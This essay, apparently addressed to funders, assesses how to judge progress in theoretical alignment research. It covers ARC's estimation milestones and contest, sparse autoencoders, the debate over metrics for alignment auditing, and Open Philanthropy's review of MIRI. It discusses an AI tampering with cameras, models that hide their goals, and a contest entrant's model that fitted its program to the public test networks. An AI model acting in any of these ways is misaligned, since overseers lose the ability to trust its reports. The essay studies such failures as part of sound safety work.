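ARC has reached two of the five rungs, but it isn't two-fifths of the way there, because the explanation is empty on both. These results show that ARC's mathematicians are good and that sampling can be beaten, but they would have been nearly as likely if nobody could ever find explanations for trained networks. ARC has a decent reason for starting there: its researchers think that a trained network keeps all the messiness of a random one and adds structure on top, and if they can't handle the mess, they would like to find out early and give up. But a funder should update mostly on results from the third rung and above.

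The best-designed milestone on the ladder is one that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set in January 2026 in *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models. One of them has 432 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The challenge is to estimate that accuracy from the weights as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. Because an estimate for one model could be right by luck, ARC suggested adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. The models are public, so anyone can run the check. ARC said it would consider success on most of its larger models a major research breakthrough, but it set no deadline.

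A stated threshold makes it easier to check a claim of success. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, a reader posted an AI-written summary of a private project. According to the summary, the project had computed the accuracy of the 432-parameter model exactly, as 0.953019, and sampling had given the same six digits. The summary didn't compare how much computation the two methods used and gave no average over noisy copies, so it didn't meet the challenge. The match is also suspect, because an estimate from a million random inputs would typically be off by about 0.0002. Such close agreement suggests that both figures came from the same inputs. A funder can make both objections without knowing how the model works.

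### Whether the ladder leads to the goal

Matolcsi's objections in 2025 were largely about what lies beyond the intermediate milestones. He compared the agenda to a bridge over the Atlantic, with the mathematicians laying bricks at the Liverpool end while the conceptual researchers laid the road in New York. Small networks doing algorithmic tasks suited ARC because, in principle, everything about them has an explanation. He feared that by choosing them, ARC was avoiding exactly the questions that worried him.

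One of them concerns the world outside the model. An AI that runs code, searches the web or talks to people succeeds partly because of how code, the web and people behave, and no analysis of its weights could cover all of that. ARC answered that the explanation only has to contain as much knowledge as the model does. Matolcsi never understood how this fitted with ARC's insistence on explaining the model's real success, not just its beliefs about its success.

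Another concerns explanations that refer to goals. People expect a shop to have food because competent staff want to stock the shelves, and they don't need to know the details. If an AI guards a diamond in a vault and people see only the camera footage, "It is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" would explain the footage equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. A method could therefore predict the footage accurately without helping anyone tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

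He also worried that a search that rewards deep explanations might waste its budget. A model may encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity connects them. The search might rediscover Newton's law of gravitation to explain both facts, and never get to the parts of the model that hide deception.

In a long reply to the objections in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) argued that the best case for the agenda rests on an intermediate goal, rather than on the big plan or useful by-products. The goal is a formal framework for explanations, developed enough for people to apply it convincingly to neural networks. Such a framework would very probably be useful for something, for the same reason that a complete reverse-engineering of networks would be.

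Matolcsi asked for an example of a use that would not run into facts learned from real-world data. After thinking it over and discussing it with others, the researcher largely conceded. The only candidate they found was estimating rare events when both the inputs and the catastrophe are formally defined, and they did not think it was compelling. The researcher still preferred to build the framework first, because that would make the later questions more concrete, but agreed that ARC should do some work on both.

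ARC's position has since changed. Christiano wrote in 2026 that the search no longer requires choosing what to explain. ARC now hopes for a single explanation, about as long as the list of weights, that covers all the structure the network has learned. The estimator would use running time to handle unstructured detail. For real-world data, ARC would learn simple facts about the environment and deduce the model's behaviour from them. "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model, so it would not qualify as one of the simple facts to start from. This is a reasonable answer to the objection, but ARC has not tested it.

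Winer's overview shows that much of ARC's plan has no intermediate milestones yet. ARC needs estimators, a way to find structure and pass it to them, a way to handle real-world data, and a definition of the behaviour to aim for. The milestones above cover the first two. ARC has spent very little time on real-world data, though Winer thinks the problem has become a series of bounded technical questions. He called the definition of good behaviour the most neglected part, and expects that nobody will be able to test ideas about it for years. Anomaly detection, which might settle the diamond case, is optional on his list. He wrote that he could not begin to say how it would work, and that nobody had turned it into a well-defined conjecture.

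Winer gives a case of the data problem that is simple enough to be a first milestone. The inputs come from a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown centre. ARC would estimate the centre from samples and use it to deduce the network's average output, which is more accurate than averaging the network's outputs on the same samples. A funder could ask for a harder version, with a threshold to meet, alongside the next milestone for trained networks.

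Matolcsi also proposed a milestone. If ARC produced one method that explained several networks doing different algorithmic tasks, he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" and would have some hope for realistic models. If the method explained networks for only one task, he would want to look at the details before changing his mind much. A critic has no reason to choose an easy milestone, so a funder can learn more when a team reaches one that a critic named in advance than when it reaches one it chose itself.

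### Surviving counterexamples

Some theory isn't ready for a benchmark because nobody has managed to state the problem formally. ARC's original problem, eliciting latent knowledge, was of this kind. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes a model that predicts camera footage in order to prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model might predict a peaceful scene even though it has internal information that the scene is false. The problem is to get the model to report that information. The visitor found the idea philosophically sensible but struggled to think of experiments to run on current models.

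ARC worked on the problem by having one researcher, the builder, propose a way to train the model and another, the breaker, describe a plausible scenario in which that method fails. The builder then changes the method or starts again. For example, the builder might first propose training a second network, the reporter, to answer questions in cases where people know the answer, in the hope that it will also answer honestly when they don't. The breaker replies that the reporter may learn to give the answer that a person watching the footage would give. Such a reporter gets every training question right but goes wrong exactly when someone has tampered with the camera.

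The builder might then penalise complicated reporters, hoping that honest reporting is the simplest strategy. The breaker can reply that if the model represents the world very differently from people, translating its knowledge may be more complicated than imitating a person. The breaker never has to show that a failure is likely, because ARC wanted a method that works even in the worst case. This standard is strict and quick to apply, since one conversation can eliminate a bad idea that would have taken months of experiments.

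The milestone for such work is a proposal that survives every known counterexample. This test is much better at exposing bad ideas than at confirming good ones, because a proposal will also survive if nobody has tried hard to break it. People can also disagree about whether a proposed counterexample is plausible.

Early in 2022, ARC opened the problem to outsiders and offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. Nobody solved the problem, and ARC published counterexamples to the main families of ideas. The contest showed that outsiders found the problem hard too. But the outsiders proposed solutions, and ARC's own staff judged them. A funder would get better evidence by paying outsiders to look for counterexamples to the group's own proposals.

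Counterexamples could also undermine the belief behind the matching sampling principle. ARC holds that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the fact itself. The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, fits this belief. A proof is probably very long, but there is a short argument for believing the conjecture. Primes thin out slowly, so if whether a number is prime were independent of whether the number two above it is prime, there would be infinitely many such pairs.

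The Hadamard conjecture is an awkward case for ARC's agenda. According to the conjecture, for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows are perpendicular. Matolcsi reported that mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, and that he and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for it. ARC was therefore more or less committed to the view that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed. Matolcsi found this an awkward belief to base an alignment agenda on, but it is useful to a funder because mathematicians could show it to be wrong.

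### When AI systems can prove the theorems

A theorem used to be about the safest milestone a theoretical agenda could offer. Outsiders could check it, and a hard one showed that the team had exceptional mathematicians. During 2026, AI systems became much better at proving hard theorems, and Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* that language models could increasingly automate ARC's technical work.

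Funders should therefore treat a proof as weaker evidence about the people who produced it, because an ordinary team's chance of proving the theorem is now closer to an outstanding team's. Choosing the right statement to prove has become relatively more important. An AI system could have immediately proved the accuracy and running-time bounds in ARC's first version of the matching sampling principle by putting the answer in the explanation. The proof would have passed a computer check but been worthless. Neyman and his colleagues did the valuable work when they saw the problem and rewrote the statement.

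Precisely stated conjectures should also be settled sooner, whether true or false. A funder who once allowed five years for such a conjecture can now reasonably ask after a few months whether the team has tried the strongest available AI systems on it, and what happened. If an AI system proved the Hadamard conjecture and the proof still gave no hint of a simple reason, that would be a serious problem for ARC. Agendas without precisely stated conjectures benefit much less, so the gap between formal and informal agendas will probably widen.

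Reaching a milestone quickly does not guarantee understanding. A computer can check a proof that is too long for any person to follow. If an AI system reached one of ARC's milestones with such a proof, ARC would know that the milestone was reachable but might not know how to reach the next one. A funder should therefore ask whether the method extends to a harder case.

AI systems also make it a bigger problem that ARC can't define this word. Many entries in the warm-up round of ARC's contest seem to have been made with help from language models, and the best appeared to feed the estimates from ARC's own algorithm into networks trained to improve on them. The contest allowed this, and ARC wants the most accurate method, whatever it is. But a score that improves this way is weaker evidence that anyone can deduce a network's behaviour. One partial remedy would be to test an estimator on trained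 networks in which an outsider has planted a rare behaviour unlike anything in the data used to build the estimator. A fitted predictor would probably miss the behaviour, while a method that really works from the weights should find it.

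## Results in toy models, and what they show about real systems

All the milestones ARC has reached are results about toy models. A toy model is a small, simplified system that researchers study because they think it shares some property with real ones. People preparing for a world where alignment is hard can hardly avoid such models, since the systems that worry them don't exist yet. A funder who pays for a toy result is assuming that the small system shares some property P with the real one, and that the method works on the small system because of P. If both assumptions are true, the method should work on the real system too.

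The real system may lack P. For example, a network with random weights has no learned structure, but a trained network does. Or the real system may have P but be too large for the method to work, because an error that is tiny after four layers can grow with every further layer. Or the method may never have depended on P. Researchers naturally start with an easy case, which may be easy for a reason they haven't noticed, such as inputs that follow a simple formula.

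Researchers can test for all of this by taking P out of the toy model to see whether the method stops working, enlarging the model until the method breaks, and trying the method on a system one step closer to the real one. Funders learn more from a team that reports where its method broke than from a team that reports one clean success.

### ARC's random networks

The researchers behind ARC's paper of May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, ran several of these tests themselves. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network of fully connected layers. Each neuron adds up the outputs of the layer before, multiplied by its weights, and outputs zero if the total is negative. With two hidden layers, the network computes

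M(x) = W₃ · ReLU(W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · x))

where ReLU is the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero, and each W is a grid of n × n weights, n being the width of the network. The researchers drew the weights at random and did no training. The task was to find the network's average output over random inputs x from a standard bell curve.

In this case, P is that each neuron in a wide random network adds up many nearly unrelated numbers, so its total roughly follows a bell curve. ARC's algorithm describes the activity in each layer by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and those from the third order up measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm computes each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, using an exact formula for the weighted sums and a truncated series for the ReLU step. The user chooses the highest order,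 K, that the algorithm tracks. In a wide network, a higher K gives a smaller error, but each extra order multiplies the computation by roughly n.

The researchers proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best version needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same error. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. In the experiments, the researchers found the true averages by running each network on about 17 billion inputs. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These figures count arithmetic operations, but ARC's code often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised it for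 the hardware.

The researchers also removed two corrections they had derived from their error analysis. Without these corrections, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider. This is good evidence that the researchers know why the method works on random networks.

The most relevant result for a world where alignment is hard concerns rare events. The researchers changed the last step to output the probability that a neuron exceeds a threshold. With a budget equivalent to about 5,700 samples, plain sampling is useless for events much rarer than one in 5,700. ARC's algorithm had a relative error under 30% for events 100 times rarer than one in 5,700, and it beat every competing method until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

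The researchers came closest to training in a small test, where they used the estimates to train a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggested that their method has good guarantees only for random networks, and the imitating network stops being random as soon as it starts to learn. The paper leaves trained networks as an open problem, because particular high-order cumulants can become important in them and the algorithm would need some kind of advice about which to track. The researchers also don't know whether they can match sampling on random networks that are very deep or very narrow.

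ARC's random networks with four hidden layers have about 330,000 weights. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center reported that the largest trained model it more or less fully understood had 32 weights. Fully understanding a model is a stricter standard than estimating its average output, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. But a 10,000-fold gap suggests that leaving out training removed most of the difficulty, and that much work remains.

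Success in several favorable cases can also be misleading about the general case. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger version of the matching sampling principle, in which deduction would always beat sampling, if only by a logarithmic factor. ARC found estimators that did so on several kinds of problem, including estimating the share of inputs that satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample doesn't refute the original principle, which requires deduction only to match sampling.

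### A public contest on the same problem

In late May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, opened a contest on random networks. Entrants submit a program that receives a network's weights and returns the average activity of each neuron. The contest counts each program's arithmetic operations, so faster hardware gives no advantage. The score, where lower is better, is the mean squared error in the last layer multiplied by the share of the operation budget used. The multiplier has a minimum so that an inaccurate program can't win by using very little computation. To award the prizes, the organisers rerun each team's chosen program on networks that nobody has seen.

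The Alignment Research Center (ARC) White-Box Estimation Challenge allowed any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the organisers wrote that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. But AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1, which had $50,000 in prizes, tended to be variations of sampling. For Phase 2, which had another $100,000 in prizes, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026.

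ARC's researchers conjecture that their method's error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. If so, the method's accuracy depends largely on the ratio of depth to width.

| Networks | Hidden layers | Width | Depth ÷ width | How methods like ARC's did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's paper | 2 | 256 | 1/128 | About 1,000 times better than sampling |
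| ARC's paper | 4 | 256 | 1/64 | 10–100 times better |
| ARC's paper | 8 | 256 | 1/32 | Worse than sampling at K = 4 |
| Contest, Phase 1 | 32 | 256 | 1/8 | Mostly lost to variations of sampling |
| Contest, Phase 2 | 16 | 1,024 | 1/64 | Final ranking depends on a private re-run |

In Phase 2 the organisers returned to the ratio at which ARC's method had already done well. There is a case for this, even though it looks like changing the test to suit the method. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which is a depth-to-width ratio of 1/128. It isn't a simple MLP, but its ratio is closer to those of the Phase 2 networks than to those of Phase 1. A win in Phase 2 would still only confirm the paper, so a funder should look to the loss in Phase 1 for new information.

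*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), written by a participant with help from a language model, is the most detailed account of Phase 1. In a separate experiment, jamesrahenry compared a simple deductive method with plain sampling across many network sizes. The deductive method stopped beating sampling before 24 layers at width 64, but stayed ahead to about 48 layers or more at width 1,024. At the network size used in Phase 1, the two performed about equally well, so a better way of sampling was enough to win. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one such method, which runs every network on the same fixed inputs, spread very evenly over all directions. Its score was 4.2 times better than that of ordinary sampling.

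Team Puffi entered both kinds of method. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* presents a mechanistic program that extends ARC's and scored about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶. The team's other program, built around a fixed set of inputs, scored about 18 times better. The mechanistic program still improved on ARC's work. According to jamesrahenry, it cut the error of ARC's third-order method by 77% on a common set of networks, although structured sampling had about an eighth of the mechanistic program's error there. The better-scoring program also used a mechanistic estimate partway through the network to correct its samples, which reduced its final error by about 18%.

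### What the leaderboard measures

The leaderboard measures accuracy per counted operation on one kind of random network, and scores sometimes reflected errors in the counting. Two entries at the top of Phase 1 had scores that no published technique could explain. They disappeared without public explanation after the organisers rescored the entries. The new leader's method was also undocumented, and its error was about a fifth of that of the best known family of fixed inputs. Another entrant disclosed a bug that halved the count for some operations, and withdrew any claim to the score that relied on it.

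Much of what the entrants learned stayed private. An earlier version of the survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites one entrant who examined 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 had scored better than the entrant's own, nearly all of them undocumented. Someone who hopes to win a prize for the best score has a reason to keep quiet. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) partly anticipated this by offering separate prizes, of $10,000 and $20,000, for ideas. ARC didn't expect the score alone to identify the work it wanted. It wrote in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it would award the prizes for ideas at its own discretion, and that it was less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code optimised by language models.

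One entrant reported that language models had done almost all of the research, idea generation and experiments. During the warm-up round the score improved suddenly, and a second model, asked to check the work, found that the first had fitted the program to the public test networks. The entrant then banned this and, as jamesrahenry records, later published 69 rejected ideas with the measurements that ruled them out. Another entrant, who wrote an 82-page report, had not edited any code by hand during the competition and suspected that many teams reached similar designs because they used similar models. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

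ARC saw the contest partly as a test of how far language models can get by improving a well-defined number, and the models got quite far. But the number was the error in an *average* output, and if alignment is hard, the worry is about rare outputs. Evenly spread inputs work very well for estimating an average but help little with an event that none of them triggers. They also exploit the perfect symmetry of the bell curve the inputs come from, which real text lacks. A contest scored on rare events would be closer to ARC's purpose, and ARC's paper suggests that mechanistic methods would have their largest lead there. At AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*|town hall in July, ARC still expected its approach to beat structured sampling in the long run, and planned to test this by building a strong version of structured sampling.

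### From superposition to sparse autoencoders

Ambitious interpretability has a toy result with a longer history. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to know why single neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. They suspected superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French. The researchers built a tiny network that squeezes a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild the original:

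h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between x and x′, giving more weight to the more important features. The researchers varied how often each feature was absent. With five features and h limited to two numbers, a network whose features were always present kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Overlapping directions cause errors mainly when two features appear together, which seldom happens when features are rare.

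If real networks work like this, researchers should be able to recover the separate directions. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express the first network's activity as a combination of a few directions from a very long list. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied one to a small language model and split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 such directions, called features, many of them easy to interpret. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers held it at a very high level, the model wrote that it was the bridge. The list was still incomplete, since Claude could name every London borough but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

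The toy finding held up in part. Real models do seem to represent many concepts as overlapping directions, and the autoencoders found some of them. Funders also needed to know whether this helped anyone do something useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested that in a March 2025 report, on the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were missing from the training examples. The team compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a single direction in the model's activity that researchers fit to labelled examples. Linear probes are about the simplest method available and take very little compute.

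The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A classifier based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One that combined about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. An autoencoder trained specially on chat data closed about half the gap. The team decided to lower the priority of this line of research.

The inference probably failed at the point where researchers no longer knew the correct features. They had chosen the toy model's features themselves, so they could check whether a method found them. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so people judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed the network's activity and how few directions they needed to do it. Better designs improved both scores, but neither measures whether the model uses those directions. The toy model also gave no reason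 to expect that a full list of features would work better than searching directly for one known concept.

Since then, researchers have made a better case for using autoencoders to find things that nobody has thought to label. Google DeepMind's team had found them helpful for noticing flaws in its data. This use matters if alignment is hard, because developers may then have no labelled examples of a model hiding its goals with which to train a probe. But this is only limited support for autoencoders, because the team deliberately tested requests unlike the labelled ones, and the probe still did better. Funders could get evidence for the remaining use from a test in which someone hides an unusual behaviour in a model and autoencoders find it when simpler tools fail.

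### The dispute over metrics

People disagree about whether alignment research should have numerical targets. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, argued for one in alignment auditing, which means investigating whether a model has hidden goals. Researchers would build a standard set of models with planted problems and let AI agents investigate them. A new tool would count as progress if it raised the agents' success rate. People who design network architectures already have such a number, and Marks thinks it lets them agree on what progress is. Without one, alignment researchers find it hard to tell which approaches are working, newcomers don't know what to work on, and a small group of prominent people largely decides what counts as important.

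Richard Ngo objected that the most important science produces new concepts, which nobody can score using the old ones. Nobody could have listed in advance the problems that Darwin's theory would solve, and physicists after Galileo would not have known which metric to improve. Ngo thinks it is healthy for researchers to be unsure what to work on when the subject is confusing, and that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. He sees machine learning's habit of improving metrics without explaining them as a large part of why alignment is a problem.

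Marks agreed that a bad metric is worse than no metric, and that most people who propose metrics will propose bad ones. But he defended a particular number that he had thought about for a long time. He also argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real, as physicists did in 1945 when they made a far bigger explosion per gram than any before it.

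The remaining, narrower disagreement is about whether anyone can choose a good metric yet, and the record so far partly supports both Marks and Ngo. ARC's contest made research cumulative in the way Marks hopes. Entrants built on each other's published parts, measured the same networks and recorded their failures. One entrant measured how much whole families of methods could achieve by giving a program the true values of some internal quantity and seeing how much its score improved. But most of the effort went into better sampling, which ARC had hoped to move away from. With autoencoders, researchers' metrics improved for two years before a comparison with a simple probe showed how little those metrics reflected usefulness. Ngo's warning fits that case well, although it took another metric to expose the problem.

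Ryan Greenblatt's concern about Marks's proposal is that current AI systems are bad at concealing secret aims, so an auditor can often catch them just by provoking them into behaviour that reveals those aims. He doesn't expect that to work on the systems that worry him most, and tools that do well against clumsy deceivers may not help against capable ones. The same concern applies to any toy model, because if alignment is hard, the test models would differ from the real target in exactly the respect that makes it hard.

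Even so, numerical targets are becoming more attractive, because AI systems are very good at pursuing them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train out ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, while improving scores on safety benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The gains also carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used, to longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. These are the right kinds of check on a result from a small system. But the study was about faults that benchmarks can already measure, and it left out harder problems such as eliciting a model's latent knowledge, the problem ARC began with.

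If AI agents can do the measurable work cheaply, a funder's money is better spent on deciding what to measure. Fabien Roger, another alignment researcher, made a related point to Marks. He expects most auditing methods to find any given planted fault either nearly always or nearly never, so small improvements in an average score mean little. He thinks the valuable and difficult part is to build test models on which every existing method fails, and then find something that works. Marks agreed that building them is the hard part. He estimated that an early one had taken 8 to 12 months of one person's work and that another of similar quality would take him 1.5 to 3 months. That is little enough work that a funder could commission one from people outside an agenda before deciding whether to renew the agenda's grant.

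## Expert review: what reviewers can and cannot tell a funder

Funders ask experts to judge whether a toy model resembles a real system, or whether a theorem brings an agenda closer to its goal, because no test can settle such questions yet. They usually ask about three things at once: quality (whether the work is correct and how hard it was to do), progress (whether it brings the agenda nearer to its own goal), and relevance (whether reaching that goal would reduce the risk from AI).

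Different people are qualified to judge whether a result is correct, what an agenda still lacks, and whether the work is relevant. A logician can check a proof about self-reference without an opinion on AI takeover. The people who know best what an agenda still lacks tend to work on it, so they have a stake in the answer. Relevance depends on what powerful AI systems will be like and on whether alignment is hard, and no university department trains people to judge either question.

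In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to get all three answers about MIRI, and much of the paperwork is public.

### How Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI

Open Philanthropy was considering a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. MIRI worked outside academia and its papers often didn't fit an established field, so few people were clearly qualified to assess them. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent five, all from agent foundations.

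Four of the five were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to prove. For example, nobody knows the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π. A sensible reasoner would put the chance that it is 7 at about one in ten, but ordinary probability theory makes it either zero or one because the digit is already fixed. One paper, on "inductive coherence", gave an algorithm whose probabilities respect the logical relations between statements. Another, on "asymptotic convergence", gave an algorithm that learns from patterns in the answers so far, such as how often each digit turns up. A draft by Vadim Kosoy offered a Bayesian account of approximation algorithms. The newest result, logical induction, combined the abilities of the first two algorithms. MIRI thought it more impressive than its older work, but had not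 written it up and asked the foundation to keep it confidential.

The remaining paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about programs that have to reason about programs like themselves. Suppose a program will install a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Gödel showed that a sufficiently strong, consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Fallenstein and Kumar built a series of logical systems inside an existing proof-checking program, each of which can be used to justify trusting a slightly weaker one.

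The foundation had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as outside reviewers, though the foundation could find only one with the right background for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. MIRI presented logical induction in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, the foundation's programme officer for AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda was meant to make AI safer. Finally, Dewey, two colleagues and the advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

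The two groups of reviewers answered different questions. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, reproduced an email in which Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explained this to MIRI (*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, 2016). The outside reviewers would judge the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and how much the results improved understanding of reasoning under limited powers of deduction. Beckstead didn't ask them about AI risk. The advisers would judge how much progress the results made on MIRI's agenda, leaving aside the agenda's merit, and then how much additional results of this kind would help with AI risk.

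### What the reviewers concluded

Open Philanthropy reported that both groups found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. Kosoy's draft received very mixed reviews. After talking to the advisers, the foundation compared the whole output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would be much faster.

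The advisers generally didn't think that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk. Some thought solutions would help but would be hard to reach. The strong consensus was that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) within 20 years.

The review reduced the foundation's grant to $500,000 for one year, but most of the reasons for making a grant had little to do with the five results. The foundation called its view of the agenda's relevance "particularly tentative", and it noted that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. It also wanted to credit MIRI for describing the alignment problem early and in depth, to keep an unusual approach going in a very small field, and to pay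 for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows what each reviewer felt able to judge. Of the three papers, Fallenstein and Kumar's did best on quality. Its outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and called the results an important milestone, but pointed out that nobody had yet tried them on an actual self-updating program. One of the advisers thought the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, while admitting to being poorly qualified to judge its technical quality. The same adviser rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research, because they expected AI systems to use logic when it helps but not to be fundamentally theorem-provers.

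The reviews of inductive coherence have more gaps. One outside reviewer left blank the questions on whether the paper's argument was defensible, how hard the results were to derive, and whether others could build on them, but explained at length why they found the results uninteresting. The algorithm takes doubly exponential time to run, and stopping it early gives no assurance that its current estimate is any good. The other outside reviewer could not judge how hard the work had been. An adviser listed ways the paper might turn out to matter, including that they had misunderstood the result, which they thought "very possible". Asked how MIRI connected the paper to AI risk, this adviser wrote that neither the paper nor MIRI's blog post really explained it. The adviser therefore had to reconstruct the goal before judging progress towards it.

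Reviewers were best at checking correctness. An outside reviewer found gaps in the proof of the main theorem on asymptotic convergence and concluded that its validity could not be established, though a repair looked possible with considerable effort. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications. A funder today can often get this kind of check from a computer, leaving reviewers more time for questions a computer can't answer.

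In an especially useful part of their form, the advisers judged whether the obstacle that worried MIRI was real and then, "assuming the obstacle is real", how much the paper did about it. One adviser doubted that self-reference would cause serious trouble for practical AI systems, but called Fallenstein and Kumar's paper a meaningful step forward if it did. This adviser found the assumptions behind the work somewhat less plausible than those behind some other safety research, but found the case for its relevance, given those assumptions, significantly stronger.

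A reviewer who calls an agenda "less promising than usual" may doubt that alignment is hard, or may think the agenda would fail even if it is. A funder who has already estimated the chance that alignment is hard needs only the second judgment. If the reviewer combines both in a single score, the funder will discount the agenda twice for the chance that alignment is easy.

### MIRI's forecasts of its own reviews

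Beckstead also asked MIRI to predict the reviews before they came in. Soares warned that he hadn't thought too hard about the numbers. The predictions for the outside reviewers were as follows.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What reviewers said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither outside reviewer was much impressed |
| Asymptotic convergence | 35% | 57% | 8% | One found gaps in the proof, the other saw little that was new |
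| Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Fallenstein and Kumar | 25% | 65% | 10% | The one outside reviewer was impressed |

He thought the advisers were more likely to see good progress on MIRI's own terms than to think such progress important for AI risk. He put the chances at 45% and 20% for inductive coherence, and at 50% and 15% for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper.

Soares correctly predicted the general tone of the reviews, and sometimes the particular complaint. He expected readers of the asymptotic convergence paper to object that it ignored standard simplifications from its field, and an adviser did. But he gave only a 10% chance of a good outside review to the paper that got the best one, and said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws.

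MIRI also told the foundation that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, gave a reason in an email before the reviews. He expected techniques that could work in a safe AI to have very simple cores, which would seem obvious to a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years. He took results that looked hard as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around" in a confusing subject. If he was right, a funder can learn little about progress from scores for difficulty, and higher scores might even mean less progress.

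If reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not an agenda is making real progress, a poor review is weak evidence against it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a funder thinks there is a 50% chance the agenda is making real progress, and that outside reviewers would be impressed 20% of the time if it is and 5% of the time if it isn't. An unimpressed reviewer then lowers the funder's estimate only to 46%, while an impressed one raises it to 80%. The review can still be worth paying for because a reviewer will occasionally be impressed.

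A year after its first evaluation of MIRI, Open Philanthropy gave it a $3.75 million grant over three years. One of the main reasons the foundation gave was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom it regarded as outstanding and who was interested in AI safety. Its advisers' views still left it sceptical of the research on balance. A critic had bet $1,000 at even odds on how this evaluation would compare with the first. The critic lost, and the money went to MIRI.

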